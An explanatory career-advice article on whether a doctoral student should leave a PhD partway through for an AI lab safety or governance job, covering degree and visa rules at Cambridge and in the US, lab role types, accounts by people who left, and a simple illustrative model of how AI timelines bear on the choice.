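# Leaving a PhD Partway Through to Join an AI Lab's Safety or Governance Team

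## What a student gives up and what a lab job offers

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people to study how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, and they sometimes hire doctoral students who have not finished their theses. Technical safety teams mostly run experiments on AI models. Governance teams study how advanced AI should be regulated and monitored, and how decisions about it should be made. Richard Ngo, who left a Cambridge PhD and joined OpenAI in 2021, is the best documented case.

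A student facing this choice usually has one to four years of the degree left and an offer for the kind of job they had hoped to get after graduating. Accepting means earning a salary instead of a stipend and working on the problem now. It also means giving up the credential (the degree as proof to other people), though the student keeps the skills they have already learned.

A lab that offers a student a job evidently does not need them to have the degree, but a later employer may. It is also unclear what the student would have learned in the remaining years of the PhD. How much those years are worth depends a good deal on the country.

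### How the degree runs in Britain and the United States

In Britain, doctoral students start research almost immediately, often after finishing a master's degree. The University of Cambridge's computer science PhD takes three to four years of individual research, or five to seven years part-time. All students begin on probation. According to the department's *Student Guide 2025-26* (2025), first-years write a report of up to 10,000 words, with a literature review, some preliminary results and a plan for completing a thesis in two more years. Two assessors read the report and interview the student, and those who pass register for the PhD. A student who completes three terms but does not qualify to register normally leaves with only a Certificate of Postgraduate Study.

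Students write a chapter-by-chapter outline of the thesis at the end of the second year, and the department expects the research to be largely complete by the end of the third. Scholarships at Cambridge usually end after nine terms, or three years, although some run for six months longer. The fourth year is for writing up, and a student who has not submitted the thesis by the end of it comes off the register.

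American PhD programmes usually take five or six years. Students spend the first year or two largely on courses, sit qualifying exams, and then turn fully to the dissertation. Many enter straight from a bachelor's degree and earn a master's along the way.

Two years into a PhD, a British student has a thesis outline and one or two years left. An American student has completed a set of courses, perhaps has a master's degree and a first paper, and still has three or four years to go. Leaving at that point saves the American more time and abandons less of a thesis. The British student is close enough to finishing that they could realistically ask the lab to hold the job until they submit. After only one year, the British student has put little into a thesis but may leave with only a certificate, while the American may be a few courses short of a master's.

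### Ways of leaving

Withdrawing is the most drastic option, and the University of Cambridge's *Withdrawing from the University* tells students to treat it as permanent. The student loses supervision, access to university facilities and, after about four weeks' notice, their email account. The university does not refund fees already paid, and anyone who leaves after the first 20 days of a term can still owe that term's fees. Funders may reclaim money they paid in advance. King's College London's withdrawal guide for taught and research postgraduates adds that leaving can also affect housing and future study, and it urges students to see both their tutor or supervisor and the college's advice service before they decide.

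A student who withdraws from a PhD can sometimes return. At the University of Cambridge, research students who chose to withdraw have up to five years to apply for reinstatement. The application can fail, and the department must still be able to support the work. If the student has been away for a long time or had made little progress, the committee that oversees research degrees may require a new application in competition with other candidates. Students who left during or after their first term would normally have to reapply this way. Returning students who still owe fees for the course normally pay the current, higher rate.

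Leaving with a master's degree softens the loss, particularly in the United States, where many PhD programmes include one. Cambridge students can ask about "changing down" to another degree to finish earlier (University of Cambridge, *Withdrawal and reinstatement*). A master's makes up for less the later a student leaves. Heil (2021), a student considering quitting, observed that leaving then would mean having spent three and a half years on a master's. Heil stayed, partly to keep research jobs open, and defended the thesis in December 2022. Heil was not choosing whether to join an AI lab, but a student who left for one at the same stage would also have spent that long on a master's.

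At the University of Cambridge, students mostly cannot use a leave of absence, which the university calls intermission, to take a permanent job while keeping their PhD place. The engineering department allows intermission for an internship or placement that will help a student's career, though not usually before the first-year review, and adds the time away to the thesis deadline. It does not accept ordinary employment as a reason. In computer science, the university suspends the stipend during intermission. A student who wants to take a full-time job can instead apply for temporary withdrawal, but the time away still counts towards the thesis deadline.

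Suppose a student leaves Cambridge for a lab after six terms and wants to return three years later, when the four-year deadline has passed. The degree requires nine terms of research, so if Cambridge agrees to reinstate the student, it moves the deadline to the end of the ninth term, which leaves about a year to finish. A student who had already completed nine terms gets no further period of study and can return only to submit the thesis and have it examined. That may be enough for someone who has all the results and only the writing left, because they can take the job, write in the evenings, and apply for reinstatement once the thesis is nearly ready. But leaving after nine terms with half the experiments still to run is close to leaving for good.

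A student could also continue the PhD part-time. The University of Cambridge's plan for a part-time computer science route set the load at 60% or 75% of full time, with a maximum of 21 terms for the slower version. The department expects full-time students to work about 40 hours a week, so 60% is roughly 24 hours. Adding a 40-hour lab job makes a 64-hour week, for years. The arrangement is more plausible if the lab also accepts part-time work. Staying registered full-time and working at the lab on the side isn't realistic, because the university recommends 6 to 10 hours of outside work a week and caps it at 20.

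Most of these options disappear for a student on a visa. The University of Cambridge's *Studying on a Student visa* sets out what happens:

- If a student withdraws, or exits with a lower degree, the university must end its sponsorship. The immigration authorities then cut the visa to 60 days, and within that time the student has to leave the country or apply for a new visa.
- Intermission for an internship unrelated to the course also ends sponsorship, however short it is. Coming back normally means applying for another student visa from abroad.
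- The university sponsors part-time students only when the reason is a disability.

A student who finishes, even early, should still have the standard period after the course to apply for a post-study work visa. Many international students therefore have few options between finishing and leaving outright. For them, the value of a lab's offer depends partly on whether the lab will sponsor a work visa, and how quickly. American immigration rules are different, and a student there would need to check them before agreeing to a start date.

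### The jobs on offer

Three kinds of post are most common. A research engineer builds and runs experiments, for example by writing the code that trains a model or tests it for dangerous behaviour. A research scientist is expected to come up with projects as well as carry them out. A governance researcher works on rules and decisions inside and outside the company.

The split between research leads and research contributors is a better guide to what a person does all day than the first two titles, which are unreliable. A widely used version of this split comes from Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of advice for people who want to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend). Charlie Rogers-Smith copied most of it, with light updates, in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). In this version, leads add value mainly by choosing good projects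 and steering them, while contributors do so mainly by executing projects quickly. Leads need strong research taste (the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing) and can get by with moderate programming skill. Contributors need strong programming skill and can get by with moderate research taste. Both need some of each skill, because a lead has to get things built and a contributor has to decide what to try next when an experiment fails.

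The career advice charity 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on risks from AI, so it is not a neutral party. Its *AI safety technical research* makes a similar distinction between leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set direction, and contributors, who focus on carrying out the research. The charity thinks lead roles are probably higher-impact in general, but it puts more weight on how well the person suits the role.

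Labs differ in how clearly they separate scientists from engineers. When Rogers-Smith wrote, DeepMind had separate titles, Research Scientist and Research Engineer, and required a PhD only for the scientists. Engineers there could also lead projects if they persuaded their manager and colleagues, but they weren't expected to. OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a "Member of Technical Staff". Rogers-Smith thought the boundary was disappearing at those two companies, partly because they cared less about degrees as signals and partly because their research depended more on engineering. A student with an offer from such a lab should probably ask who picks the projects, since they can't tell from the job title.

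Theoretical safety research, which proceeds by mathematics and argument, has far fewer contributor posts than experimental work. In May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation that offered them, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. 80,000 Hours later found some at Anthropic and DeepMind, but thought most were in universities, for instance as PhD places. A student who wants to do theory may therefore have a better chance of doing it by staying in their PhD than by looking for a lab job.

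Governance work is less standardised. In a 2023 review of jobs at leading labs, 80,000 Hours reported that the companies often had too few staff to write and carry out good internal policies, such as rules for testing their own models, or to work out what to ask of governments. One company's policy can also influence others. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a later version of that review, gives the example of Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" of summer 2023, which ties safety measures to how capable a model is. The policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind, which both created something similar within about a year.

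Labs also offer access to more advanced systems than outsiders can use, which a university department can rarely match. For people early in their careers, though, 80,000 Hours expects the main benefits to be the skills and contacts they take with them and the company's name on their CV. That name may partly replace the missing degree as a credential.

### Where the degree is a requirement

A PhD is most clearly needed for becoming a professor, a job that involves teaching and supervising doctoral students as well as leading research. Both 80,000 Hours and Rogers-Smith treat the degree as compulsory for it. A student who leaves and later wants an academic career will almost certainly have to go back and finish, or start again.

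Research lead posts in industry have less strict requirements. Apart from DeepMind's rule for scientists, the labs Rogers-Smith covered did not formally require a doctorate, though most of the people who led projects had one. The guide mentions ten people without PhDs who, as of April 2022, were doing a lead's work and clearly deserved funding. It adds that several of them might do much better work in five years if they got the degree. Contributors can also become leads on the job, although an engineer has less time for research than a doctoral student.

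A doctorate helps candidates get some policy and governance jobs, especially where the employer wants a recognised expert to meet officials, but it is seldom formally required.

Machine learning engineering is the area where people in the field put the least weight on a PhD. 80,000 Hours says there are often better ways to prepare for contributor roles, such as working as a software engineer, and cites two engineers it interviewed who had very successful careers without a PhD. Their careers show that this route can work, but not how often it does. Even Adam Gleave, who wrote *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, grants that the degree is not the best preparation for most roles.

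The labs' descriptions of whom they would interview fit this picture. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview aspiring research engineers who shared its interests and could reproduce an ordinary machine learning paper within a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic set the bar at being able to add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. A student partway through a PhD may well be able to do either already.

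## Accounts by people who left

### Leaving with an offer in hand

Richard Ngo had already worked at an AI lab before starting the PhD he left. After a master's at Cambridge focused on machine learning and an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, he joined DeepMind's alignment team in 2018 as a research engineer. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he spent most of his first year there on engineering and the second trying to understand the alignment problem better. DeepMind hadn't really hired him to do the latter. He thought he might have been able to do it there anyway, but a PhD offered more time and freedom.

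Ngo mainly wanted to think about these questions and figured that he "may as well get a PhD out of it", especially since British PhDs are short. In his Cambridge thesis, which was in the philosophy of machine learning, he examined how far the development of AI resembles the biological and cultural evolution of human intelligence. His mentors were mostly philosophers of science. They knew less about AI, but he valued them as very careful thinkers.

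Ngo, who by then had also left OpenAI, gave a second account in 2026 in *Dreamers and Doomers*, an episode of the Manifold podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He said he had decided to leave DeepMind before OpenAI offered him anything, because he wanted to work on basic questions, such as what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as humans in all areas) and the basis for arguments that it threatens humanity. The philosophy of machine learning was barely a field, so he spent the year mostly looking into whatever interested him.

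The PhD gave Ngo freedom, but outside a lab he could no longer use the largest models and missed out on many of the discussions inside the companies. Then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, messaged him on Facebook, looking for an in-house futurist to think through what advanced AI might lead to. About a year into the PhD, Ngo left to join OpenAI's governance team. He would have wanted to work somewhere like OpenAI after graduating anyway, so he saw little reason to wait another two or three years.

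Ngo thinks he got most of the value of the PhD in that first year. He had practised leading his own research and learned to be more careful with difficult conceptual problems, and he expected diminishing returns from staying. He was guessing about years he didn't do, and his view probably fits his situation better than most people's, because he arrived with two years of lab experience and went straight into his own research. An American PhD student who left after a first year spent mostly on courses would have had far less practice at choosing and leading research.

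Ngo told 80,000 Hours that "it would have been a reasonable choice to finish the PhD," although OpenAI's offer was significantly better for him personally. He called his path unusual and said it was hard to draw general lessons from it. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether too many people stick with PhDs that aren't serving them, Ngo pointed out that a lot of students already drop out. He thought it plausible that people in machine learning stay too long, but did not hold the view strongly. He agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that the choice is harder in fields where the degree matters more.

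Ngo's job at OpenAI was at least as unusual as his path to it. He told Manifold that he had a lot of intellectual freedom and met Altman fairly regularly, and he doubted that the post would have existed without Altman's personal interest. As far as he knew, one other person had held a similar role before him, and OpenAI has since appointed another. Students can't plan on such an offer. Most lab jobs come with a manager and an existing research agenda, so they are a worse substitute for the freedom of a PhD.

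Ngo also thought he would have struggled to create such a role at DeepMind, partly because the company then cared more about academic credentials and wanted people to have PhDs. He said in 2022 that OpenAI and Anthropic were very open to having people without PhDs, and sometimes without undergraduate degrees, lead research or run big teams. He was comparing two quite different jobs held at different times, but his account fits DeepMind's old rule that research scientists needed a doctorate. OpenAI gave him a more philosophical post without a PhD, though finishing his might have helped him get one at DeepMind.

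### Ngo's career since OpenAI

Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024 after about three years. In a message to colleagues, reported in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* (2024), he wrote that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had left him less confident that his work there would do good in the long run. He had also come to think that contributing to making AGI go well, as opposed to making it at all, was much harder than he had realised. He added that he had really enjoyed his time at the company. DatacenterDynamics quoted another part of the message, in which he said there was "no single main driver" of the decision.

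He has worked independently since then. His research is mostly theoretical and treats an intelligent agent as a collection of smaller agents, each with its own goals, which sometimes cooperate and sometimes conflict. He told Manifold that he would like to continue this way "ideally indefinitely", because even subtle pressures inside research institutions affect what people work on. He gave the example of tenured professors, who could in theory study anything but tend to stick with what they did before tenure.

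This is close to what Ngo originally wanted from the PhD, and he has again accepted being outside the labs. Not having the degree doesn't seem to have held him back. But as an independent researcher he doesn't need an employer to overlook it, and he was already well known in the field by the time he left OpenAI. His career so far is therefore weak evidence of how a university or government department would treat a less prominent person who had left a PhD.

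Ngo is also not urging students to join the labs now. In recent forum comments, he wrote that he had disengaged from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and through which many people enter AI safety. He thought it very plausible that the movement would mainly end up as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and that this would mostly be bad. He saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by how many members they place in jobs. In 2022 he was "reasonably happy" with having left Cambridge, and he does not express regret about it in these comments.

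### Leaving before there is an offer

Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks, with no job lined up. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ziegler described starting the program with almost no machine learning experience. Ziegler's undergraduate research was in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves correctly, so doing useful research at Stanford would have required a lot of catching up. More importantly, Ziegler wanted to work on AI safety but had no idea that seemed likely to make a big difference. A medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, added to the stress.

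Ziegler took a leave of absence at that point rather than withdrawing, and spent the next couple of months thinking about what to do and working on small projects, including helping with research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Ziegler then applied to OpenAI and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and spent about six weeks preparing for the OpenAI interview.

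Ziegler prepared using a list of about fifty important papers in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Josh Achiam, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, had compiled the list. Ziegler and a housemate read one or two papers a day and picked a handful to reproduce, writing the code and then debugging and tuning it until it worked reasonably well. Both organisations made offers, and Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team, later moving to Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

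Wiblin contrasted the six weeks of reading with the four to seven years that a PhD might have taken. Ziegler agreed that the reading had been a much more effective path, but said the PhD years would hopefully have included some useful safety research as well as preparation. The comparison also leaves out his earlier years of computer science. He already had a strong enough background to get into Stanford for machine learning without having studied it.

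Ziegler worked mainly as a research contributor. The research scientists came up with most of the ideas, and Ziegler implemented them and decided things like which experiment to run next. That suited Ziegler, who had left partly for lack of a research agenda. Ngo had the opposite problem at DeepMind, where he had his own research questions but worked as an engineer. A student thinking of leaving should probably work out whether they have questions of their own, because a contributor job solves the problem of lacking an agenda but could easily frustrate someone who already has one.

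Catherine Olsson, who took part in the same interview, spent three years in a neuroscience PhD at New York University and left with a master's degree. Olsson would have left after two years, but the university was less lenient than Stanford about leaves of absence, so Olsson spent a third year trying to make it work. The lab and the project were good, but Olsson was unhappy for a long time without knowing why, and eventually decided that being unhappy was enough reason to leave. Looking back, Olsson thought the likely causes were solitary work, slow feedback, and being curious about the subject without having a particular goal in studying it.

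In spring 2016, while still deciding, Olsson wrote to Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and an acquaintance from MIT, to ask about jobs. OpenAI suggested a trial, and Olsson spent afternoons and evenings building an interface to one of its tools. The trial went well, and Olsson moved to San Francisco without a firm offer, hoping OpenAI would work out and knowing the city had other jobs worth considering. OpenAI then hired Olsson as a software engineer.

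AI safety played a fairly small part in Olsson's decision. Olsson had expected to end up doing data science at a dull company, and was drawn to machine learning partly by the prestige and the pay, although friends' worries about the long-term effects of AI also mattered. At OpenAI, Olsson first worked on Universe, a project for training AI systems on ordinary computer games, and then on measuring the progress of a system that played the game Dota 2. Olsson started to move towards work on AI's long-term effects only after seeing how few people were thinking seriously about them. By 2018 Olsson was at Google Brain, working on how to tell whether a model has learned what its developers intended.

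People who leave a PhD early may miss learning to pick a research direction and lead it alone, which a PhD is supposed to teach. Olsson reported not yet being strong at this in 2018, and was working on it because it would open up more projects. Three years of a PhD had not taught Olsson the skill, so it's unclear whether two more would have.

Both thought a student needs a purpose of their own to do well in a PhD. Olsson compared the degree to a hackerspace, a shared workshop full of tools, which is useful to people who arrive with a project but not to those who start plugging things together. Olsson advised against going straight from an undergraduate degree, where other people set the tasks, to a PhD, where nobody does. A side project or a job with some unstructured time would let people find out how they work without instructions while less is at stake.

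Olsson also told listeners that the path into safety work might be shorter than they thought and that they should try applying. Olsson was talking about conditions in 2018, when OpenAI's safety team had about six people and was opening a post for a software engineer with no machine learning experience.

### Setting a date to reconsider

Jan Wehner left his PhD more recently. *Jan Wehner*, a profile by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes his project at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany on representation engineering, a technique for finding concepts inside a language model, as directions in its internal activity, and using them to steer its behavior. His PhD was already on AI safety, so unlike Olsson, he wasn't changing fields.

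In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* (2025), Wehner writes that before starting he committed to reassess later whether the PhD was still right for him, and to be prepared to leave if it wasn't. When the time came, he was unhappy and unproductive, and no longer believed his work would have much impact. He left, and says the decision turned out great.

Wehner says the early commitment made the decision easier. Quitting can feel like failing or letting people down, and he thinks this keeps many students in PhDs they should leave. A student who has agreed in advance to a review doesn't have to treat asking whether to leave as a sign of failure. Such an agreement might have helped Olsson, who spent a long time looking for a reason to be unhappy before feeling free to go.

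He doesn't give a date for the review or say what would have persuaded him to stay. Students who copy the idea would benefit from deciding both in advance, since otherwise they could leave because of one bad month. At Cambridge, the first-year assessment is a natural date because students get an outside opinion on their work then. They could write down beforehand what they hope to have by that point, such as a result they care about or a supervisor willing to back their next idea.

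Wehner then moved into governance. His staff profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, lists a winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then his current post as a researcher on the institute's frontier security team. Neither organisation is an AI lab. Before leaving his PhD, he had published his doctoral research at NeurIPS and EMNLP, two major conferences, so employers could read his work even though he hadn't finished the degree. His essay makes a broader case against PhDs, but he warns that his experience comes from one technical programme in Germany and that some of his advice is second-hand.

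### Changing the topic instead

A second-year American PhD student researching molecules became convinced that advanced AI was a serious danger. Someone then asked why the student was still working on molecules. The student expected to spend another four years on the wrong subject if nothing changed. Some students who want to work on AI safety can do so without leaving their PhD, but this student's adviser didn't share the concern about advanced AI and seemed unlikely to support a switch.

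Changing topic was also risky, because it meant giving up a paid research position with no promise of funding after the summer. If no other professor took the student on, they might have gone into serious debt or had to stop their studies. They asked AI safety researchers and the university's confidential advice services for help. They also imagined that a year had passed and the switch had been a terrible mistake, wrote down what might have caused it, and addressed the few reasons they found.

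The student found a new adviser and arranged to spend the summer at CHAI, working partly on an idea they had proposed in their application. The old adviser argued against the move but respected it. The student stayed in the PhD program and began working on safety several years earlier than if they had finished the original thesis first.

This option is most useful to a student who likes research but has the wrong subject, and it depends on finding someone at the university willing to supervise the new topic. It wouldn't have helped Wehner, who already had a safety topic, or given Ngo access to OpenAI's models. Olsson disliked the solitary work and slow feedback, which a new topic probably wouldn't have fixed.

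### Whose accounts reach readers

Of the four leavers, only Ngo describes having a firm offer before deciding to go. The others had something else to rely on. Olsson had a computer science degree and a successful trial at OpenAI, Ziegler could program well and was on leave from Stanford, and Wehner had published papers. Contacts also helped. Olsson already knew Brockman, and Wehner had founded a student AI safety group in Delft during his earlier studies. A student with no offer, no publications and little programming experience would take a much bigger risk than any of them did.

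Where the timing is clear, they also left fairly early. Ziegler left after two weeks, Ngo after about a year, and Olsson after three years of an American PhD. None of the four describes leaving a nearly finished thesis, so their accounts are of limited use to a student with six months of writing left.

None of them expresses regret either, but this is weak evidence that leaving usually goes well, because of a selection effect. 80,000 Hours interviewed Ziegler and Olsson partly to show listeners how to get into safety research without finishing a PhD, so it needed people who had done that. Someone who left, failed to find a job in the field and went into something unrelated is unlikely to be invited for an interview, and may not want to write about the experience.

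Public accounts could greatly overstate how often leaving goes well. Suppose 100 students leave PhDs for safety work, and it goes well for 50 and badly for 50. If one in five of the first group tells their story publicly but only one in fifty of the second does, readers will find ten happy accounts and one unhappy one.

Some accounts of moving into AI safety are unhappy. One person who tried to switch into the field wrote that people in a position to judge kept calling them very well qualified, while their job applications were unsuccessful. Students who happily stayed in their PhDs are probably also missing from these accounts, since finishing is the expected outcome and few people write an essay about turning down a lab job.

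The timing of the interviews also matters. Ngo still worked at OpenAI when he told 80,000 Hours that he was happy with how things had turned out, and Ziegler had been there for only about four months at the time of the 2018 interview. Four months is long enough to know whether a job is enjoyable, but too short to find out whether a missing degree will make it harder to get the next one.

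## Arguments for leaving and for finishing

### What labs offer that universities lack

Jan Wehner's *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* makes a general case for working at a company, or at least close to one. Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and now runs the alignment research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues for the degree in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. He describes his own PhD as a great experience. Wehner and Gleave each recommend roughly what they did themselves, but they agree on more than their titles suggest.

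Wehner argues that people inside a company know which problems are urgent. They hear about safety issues as they arise and learn what evidence would convince a decision-maker. Academics often have to guess, and may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter much. Gleave agrees with much of this, saying that a PhD is excellent at teaching students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety. Gleave suggests that students learn this through safety conferences, time at a safety hub in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, or an internship on a lab's safety team. Students can do these things without leaving their PhD, so the argument supports spending some time at a lab more than it supports leaving for good.

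Wehner also has the impression that most academic papers have no effect on the world, whereas people at a company can put their solutions straight into use. He makes an exception for fundamental research, which nobody expects to apply immediately. The argument may be stronger for governance work inside labs. According to Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023), labs are often willing to adopt proposals that don't interfere with building more capable models, as long as someone does the work of implementing them. Outsiders rarely know enough about how a lab works to make specific proposals. Working inside a lab matters less for research on what governments should do. Ngo thought a complete beginner could plausibly add to what is known about one narrow topic, such as detecting data centres, within six months.

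Universities also have much less computing power, and academics can't inspect the internal workings of the most advanced models. A commenter on Wehner's essay called the shortage of computing power "a medium-sized deal". Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, but then need someone with a bigger budget to like the result and try it at scale. The shortage matters less in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), building benchmarks and theory. Even so, the commenter regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power. A student can judge how much the shortage affects their own thesis by listing the experiments they have given up on because of it.

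Wehner and Gleave disagree most about feedback. Wehner says people learn fastest when they find out quickly whether something worked, but PhD projects run for months or years, often with one supervisor meeting a week. Gleave thinks those meetings are the main attraction of a PhD. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell straight away whether it is promising, so a student can get useful feedback on a new idea every week.

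They describe different kinds of feedback. An engineer whose manager looks at their experiments every day will soon run better experiments, but may learn little about which ones are worth running. A student with an absent supervisor is slow to learn either skill. Wehner himself says a great mentor matters more than the type of institution.

### Training to lead research

Gleave's argument is about research leads. Gleave says someone who wants to be a very good research contributor should join a strong engineering team, because they will learn research execution faster there than in a PhD. But managers at industry labs often set the agenda, so contributors get few chances to practise developing their own ideas. A PhD student with a hands-off supervisor has three to five years of funding and can work on almost anything. Gleave thinks that is long enough to try two or more ambitious research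 agendas, though many students spend it on safe, incremental work.

Wehner accepts that developing research taste is a good reason to do a PhD, but he warns that some students never get the freedom it requires, because a professor hired them for one funded project or rejects most of their ideas. He also points out that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Gleave, however, observes that most research leads at the labs seem to have PhDs. Neither fact is much evidence of what the training does, since ambitious researchers may have chosen PhDs anyway and labs used to ask for them.

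Even a student who becomes a good research lead may struggle to find a job that uses the skill. A research lead who commented on a copy of the post by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan found the options unattractive. According to the commenter, large funders mostly wanted work in a few areas, and small ones took months to decide and then paid for a year at a time. Universities expected people to move and teach a lot, and paid well below a contributor's salary. The commenter agreed that the field needs more leads, but was uncomfortable persuading people to become leads until there were better jobs.

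Another reply to Wehner argues, more practically, that a PhD is the easiest research funding to get for someone who doesn't already have one. The person who wrote it was also advertising a doctoral training centre at Lancaster University, but Wehner makes a similar point. He writes that good PhD programmes are often easier to get into than safety jobs, and that a PhD may be the best option for someone who has tried and failed to get such a job. A student with a lab offer doesn't have that problem, but leaving still means giving up secure funding for their own ideas, which they may find hard to replace if the job disappoints them.

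### What changes two years in

Most of this advice is for people deciding whether to start a PhD. A student who is two years in should count only the remaining years, because the first two have been spent whether they stay or go. The time already invested is therefore not a reason to stay, despite the common feeling that leaving would waste it. Counting only the remaining years also strengthens the case for finishing as the end gets closer, since a student with one year left needs only that year to get the degree, compared with five for someone starting a five-year programme.

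The training is also spread unevenly over those years. Gleave advises students to spend the first year or two learning to carry out research under close supervision, on other people's ideas if necessary, and then to work increasingly on their own. A student who follows this plan and leaves after two years has learned what an engineering job teaches just as well, but misses most of the practice at leading research. But the remaining years are worth less if the student will mostly spend them finishing a project they no longer believe in.

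Gleave tells PhD applicants to ask how good a researcher and mentor their supervisor is, how interested the supervisor is in AI safety, and how freely they could choose projects. Applicants have to rely on current students for the answers, but a third-year student can answer from experience.

### How much time is left

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds human experts. Gleave says it typically takes around five years to become a research lead, which looks like a poor use of time for someone with a timeline of five years or less. Someone with a ten-year timeline would have about five years left to use the training.

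A simple model with made-up inputs illustrates how this works for a student partway through a PhD. It measures only the usefulness of the student's work, not their pay or happiness.

- T is the number of years in which the work still matters.
- r is the number of years left in the PhD.
- w is the worth of a PhD year, if a year at the lab is worth 1.
- m is the worth of a later year after finishing, relative to the same year if the student had left now.

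A student who leaves now does T years of work, each worth 1. A student who finishes spends r more years on the PhD, each worth w, and then does T − r years of work, each worth m, for a total of rw + m(T − r). Finishing is therefore worth more if m is greater than (T − rw)/(T − r). The table gives this threshold for several cases.

| Years the work still matters (T) | One year left, w = 0.3 | Three years left, w = 0.3 | Three years left, w = 0.7 |
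|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.18 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

Consider the case where a student has three years left and a PhD year is worth 0.3 of a lab year. If only the next five years matter, the degree would have to make the student about twice as useful in each later year as someone who had spent those three years at a lab for finishing to match leaving. If the next ten years matter, it would have to make them 30% more useful. A student who wants to be a contributor may well be less useful in those later years if they finish, since Gleave expects them to learn faster on an engineering team. Leaving is then better however long the timeline is, as long as a PhD year is worth less than a lab year. The degree could make a future lead at least twice as useful, because a few research projects matter far more than the rest and choosing better ones makes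 a large difference.

Some career advice holds that timelines should hardly affect the decision, because a person's fit for a PhD matters much more. The model partly supports this. With one year left, shortening T from ten years to five raises the threshold only from 1.08 to 1.18. With three years left, a student who expects m to be 1.5 should finish if T is ten and leave if T is five. Timelines can therefore decide the matter for people in the middle of the range, but not for someone who is miserable and unproductive.

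The same advice includes a warning against treating a forecast's median as a date, and the model supports it. Suppose T is equally likely to be 5 or 20 years, the student has three years left, and w is 0.3. The threshold is then 1.22, much closer to the threshold for 20 years than for 5, because most of the student's expected working years fall in the long scenario.

In 2023, Ngo advised beginners to look for the best mentor they could find, even one outside alignment, but added that "PhDs are long enough, and timelines short enough" that they should make sure the mentor would be excited to supervise some alignment-relevant research. In the model, such a supervisor raises w. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 2.05 to 1.45 if T is five, but only from 1.12 to 1.05 if T is twenty, so Ngo's condition matters most to people who expect AI to advance quickly. A PhD year can produce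 useful work. One of Ngo's favourite interpretability papers was by Collin Burns, then in the second year of a PhD, and colleagues.

Forecasters disagree widely about T. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted later that month, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI surpassing all human experts before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

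If a student's work stops mattering once AI can do all of it, T would be about four years under Patel's forecast and about thirteen under Erdil's median. With three years left and w at 0.3, the thresholds are 3.1 and 1.21. But human work could lose its value before AI can do all of it, or people could still have important choices to make afterward.

Some forecasts leave no time to finish. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If the model reflects this forecast by giving T a one-third chance of being 1 and a two-thirds chance of being 10, the threshold for a student with three years left rises only from 1.30 to 1.35. The increase is small because leaving gains the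 student just one year of lab work in the short scenario. If that year mattered five times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold would be about 1.55.

AI is also changing the jobs themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

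That is close to the split between contributors and leads. If agents take over more of the execution, the contributor job a student leaves for may change quickly. Research taste should become more valuable for as long as humans have to supply it, but that could be a short time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could do safety research too. A student with three years left at the end of 2026 would graduate after that date.

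So far the model assumes that the lab job will still be available after graduation. Suppose instead that the student has a 70% chance of getting it and otherwise takes a job worth 0.5 a year. With T at ten and three years left, 0.7m + 0.15 has to exceed 1.30, so the threshold for m rises to about 1.64. A firm promise from the lab to hold the job would lower it to 1.30 again. In one respect the model overstates the value of leaving, because it assumes that the person who leaves stays in equally useful work for all T years, but labs can close teams and the next employer may want the degree.

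### Whether a lab is the right place to go

The model also counts every lab year as useful, which many people who worry about AI would dispute. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, 80,000 Hours recommends considering safety, governance and security posts, and counts some of them among the highest-impact jobs available. It thinks most other jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems, and advises readers to avoid them unless they have great trust in the company's leadership.

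In 2023, the charity 80,000 Hours guessed that many roles advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful. Events at OpenAI then made it more cautious, and it revised its review in 2024. Senior safety staff had left OpenAI, reportedly because the company had not given their team the computing power it had publicly promised, and OpenAI had then dissolved the team.

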